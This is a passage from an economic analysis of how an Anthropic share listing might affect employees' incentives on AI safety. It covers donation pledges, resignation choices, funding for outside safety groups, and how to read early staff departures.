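This is below 1 only if w(1 + m) is below 1. With a one-for-one match, the pledge makes her care less about the price only if a donated dollar is worth less than 50 cents to her. A dedicated donor will value it at more than that, so the match gives the most altruistic employees another reason to want the shares to rise. They may then think that a delay for safety would do more harm than good, because it would take money from malaria nets or research on AI risk.

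The effect ends once the charity sells the shares. A company that wanted its staff to judge safety without thinking about the share price would encourage charities to sell quickly. This is harder for the founders, who cannot sell most of their stock for a year. While their gifts remain in Anthropic stock, a 10 percent fall would cost the causes they support about $11 billion.

Pledges can also affect the decision to leave. The employee with $0.5 million in savings, $33 million vested and $33 million unvested would lose 0.69 in utility by resigning. If she irrevocably pledged half of her vested shares, resigning would leave her with $17 million instead of $50 million, a loss of ln(50 / 17), or about 1.08. The pledge would thus make her more dependent on her unvested shares. If she pledged half of those as well, the loss would be about 0.68, almost the same as without a pledge, but leaving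 would also deprive the charities of their half of the unvested shares and any match on it.

### Money for safety work outside the lab

Some of these gifts could pay safety researchers to work elsewhere. If the recipients spent 1 percent of the founders' pledged $113 billion on AI safety each year, that $1.13 billion could pay more than 2,200 people $500,000 each. Donors may well prefer global health or other causes, but even a small share of the total would be a lot of money for independent research groups.

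The listing makes leaving more attractive to a safety-focused employee. She would no longer have to choose between a leading lab and poorly funded work elsewhere. With a few million dollars from her own shares, she could accept a modest salary or start a group. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie found that high earners left for start-ups after other companies went public, and a natural equivalent here would be leaving for a new safety institute. Anthropic's retention rate would fall, although the total number of people working on safety might not change.

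Moving to an outside group is a disadvantage for researchers whose work requires access to the newest models. Such a group can test a model after release, but it may not see the decisions made during training. Donors could reduce this problem by paying for computing power and asking labs to give outside researchers earlier access.

Outside groups might also find it hard to criticise the company whose shares fund them. A group with an endowment of $100 million in Anthropic stock would lose $10 million if its report caused the price to fall by 10 percent. Selling the stock would remove that risk, but the group might still hope for more gifts from Anthropic employees. The safest donors for an independent evaluator would be people who had given the money irrevocably and had no say in how it was used.

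### How to read the first departures

Departures in the first few weeks after the listing cannot show how wealth has affected employees' commitment. Employees who want to leave have good reasons to wait, since they can sell another 35 percent of their shares after the company reports its first results and may be close to a vesting date. Few resignations before then would be weak evidence of loyalty.

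A cluster of early resignations could also be normal. Zeki Data's growth and hiring figures implied that Anthropic lost about seven of every 100 researchers and engineers a year. At that rate, a company of 5,300 would lose about 31 people in an ordinary month and could easily lose 40 by chance. If 300 of its staff worked on safety, one or two of them would usually leave each month, but four or more would leave in about one month in ten, and journalists looking for an effect of the listing would probably write about those departures.

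It would be more useful to compare departures around the annual results of 2026 between safety staff hired in 2022, who have vested their original grants, and those hired in 2025, who have not. If the listing matters because it provides cash, departures should rise after the release mainly among the 2022 hires, who would forfeit little by leaving. If departures rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something other than vesting, such as a safety decision or better jobs elsewhere. Later grants could blur the difference between the groups, so Anthropic, which alone has the data, would have to compare people by the amount they still had unvested.
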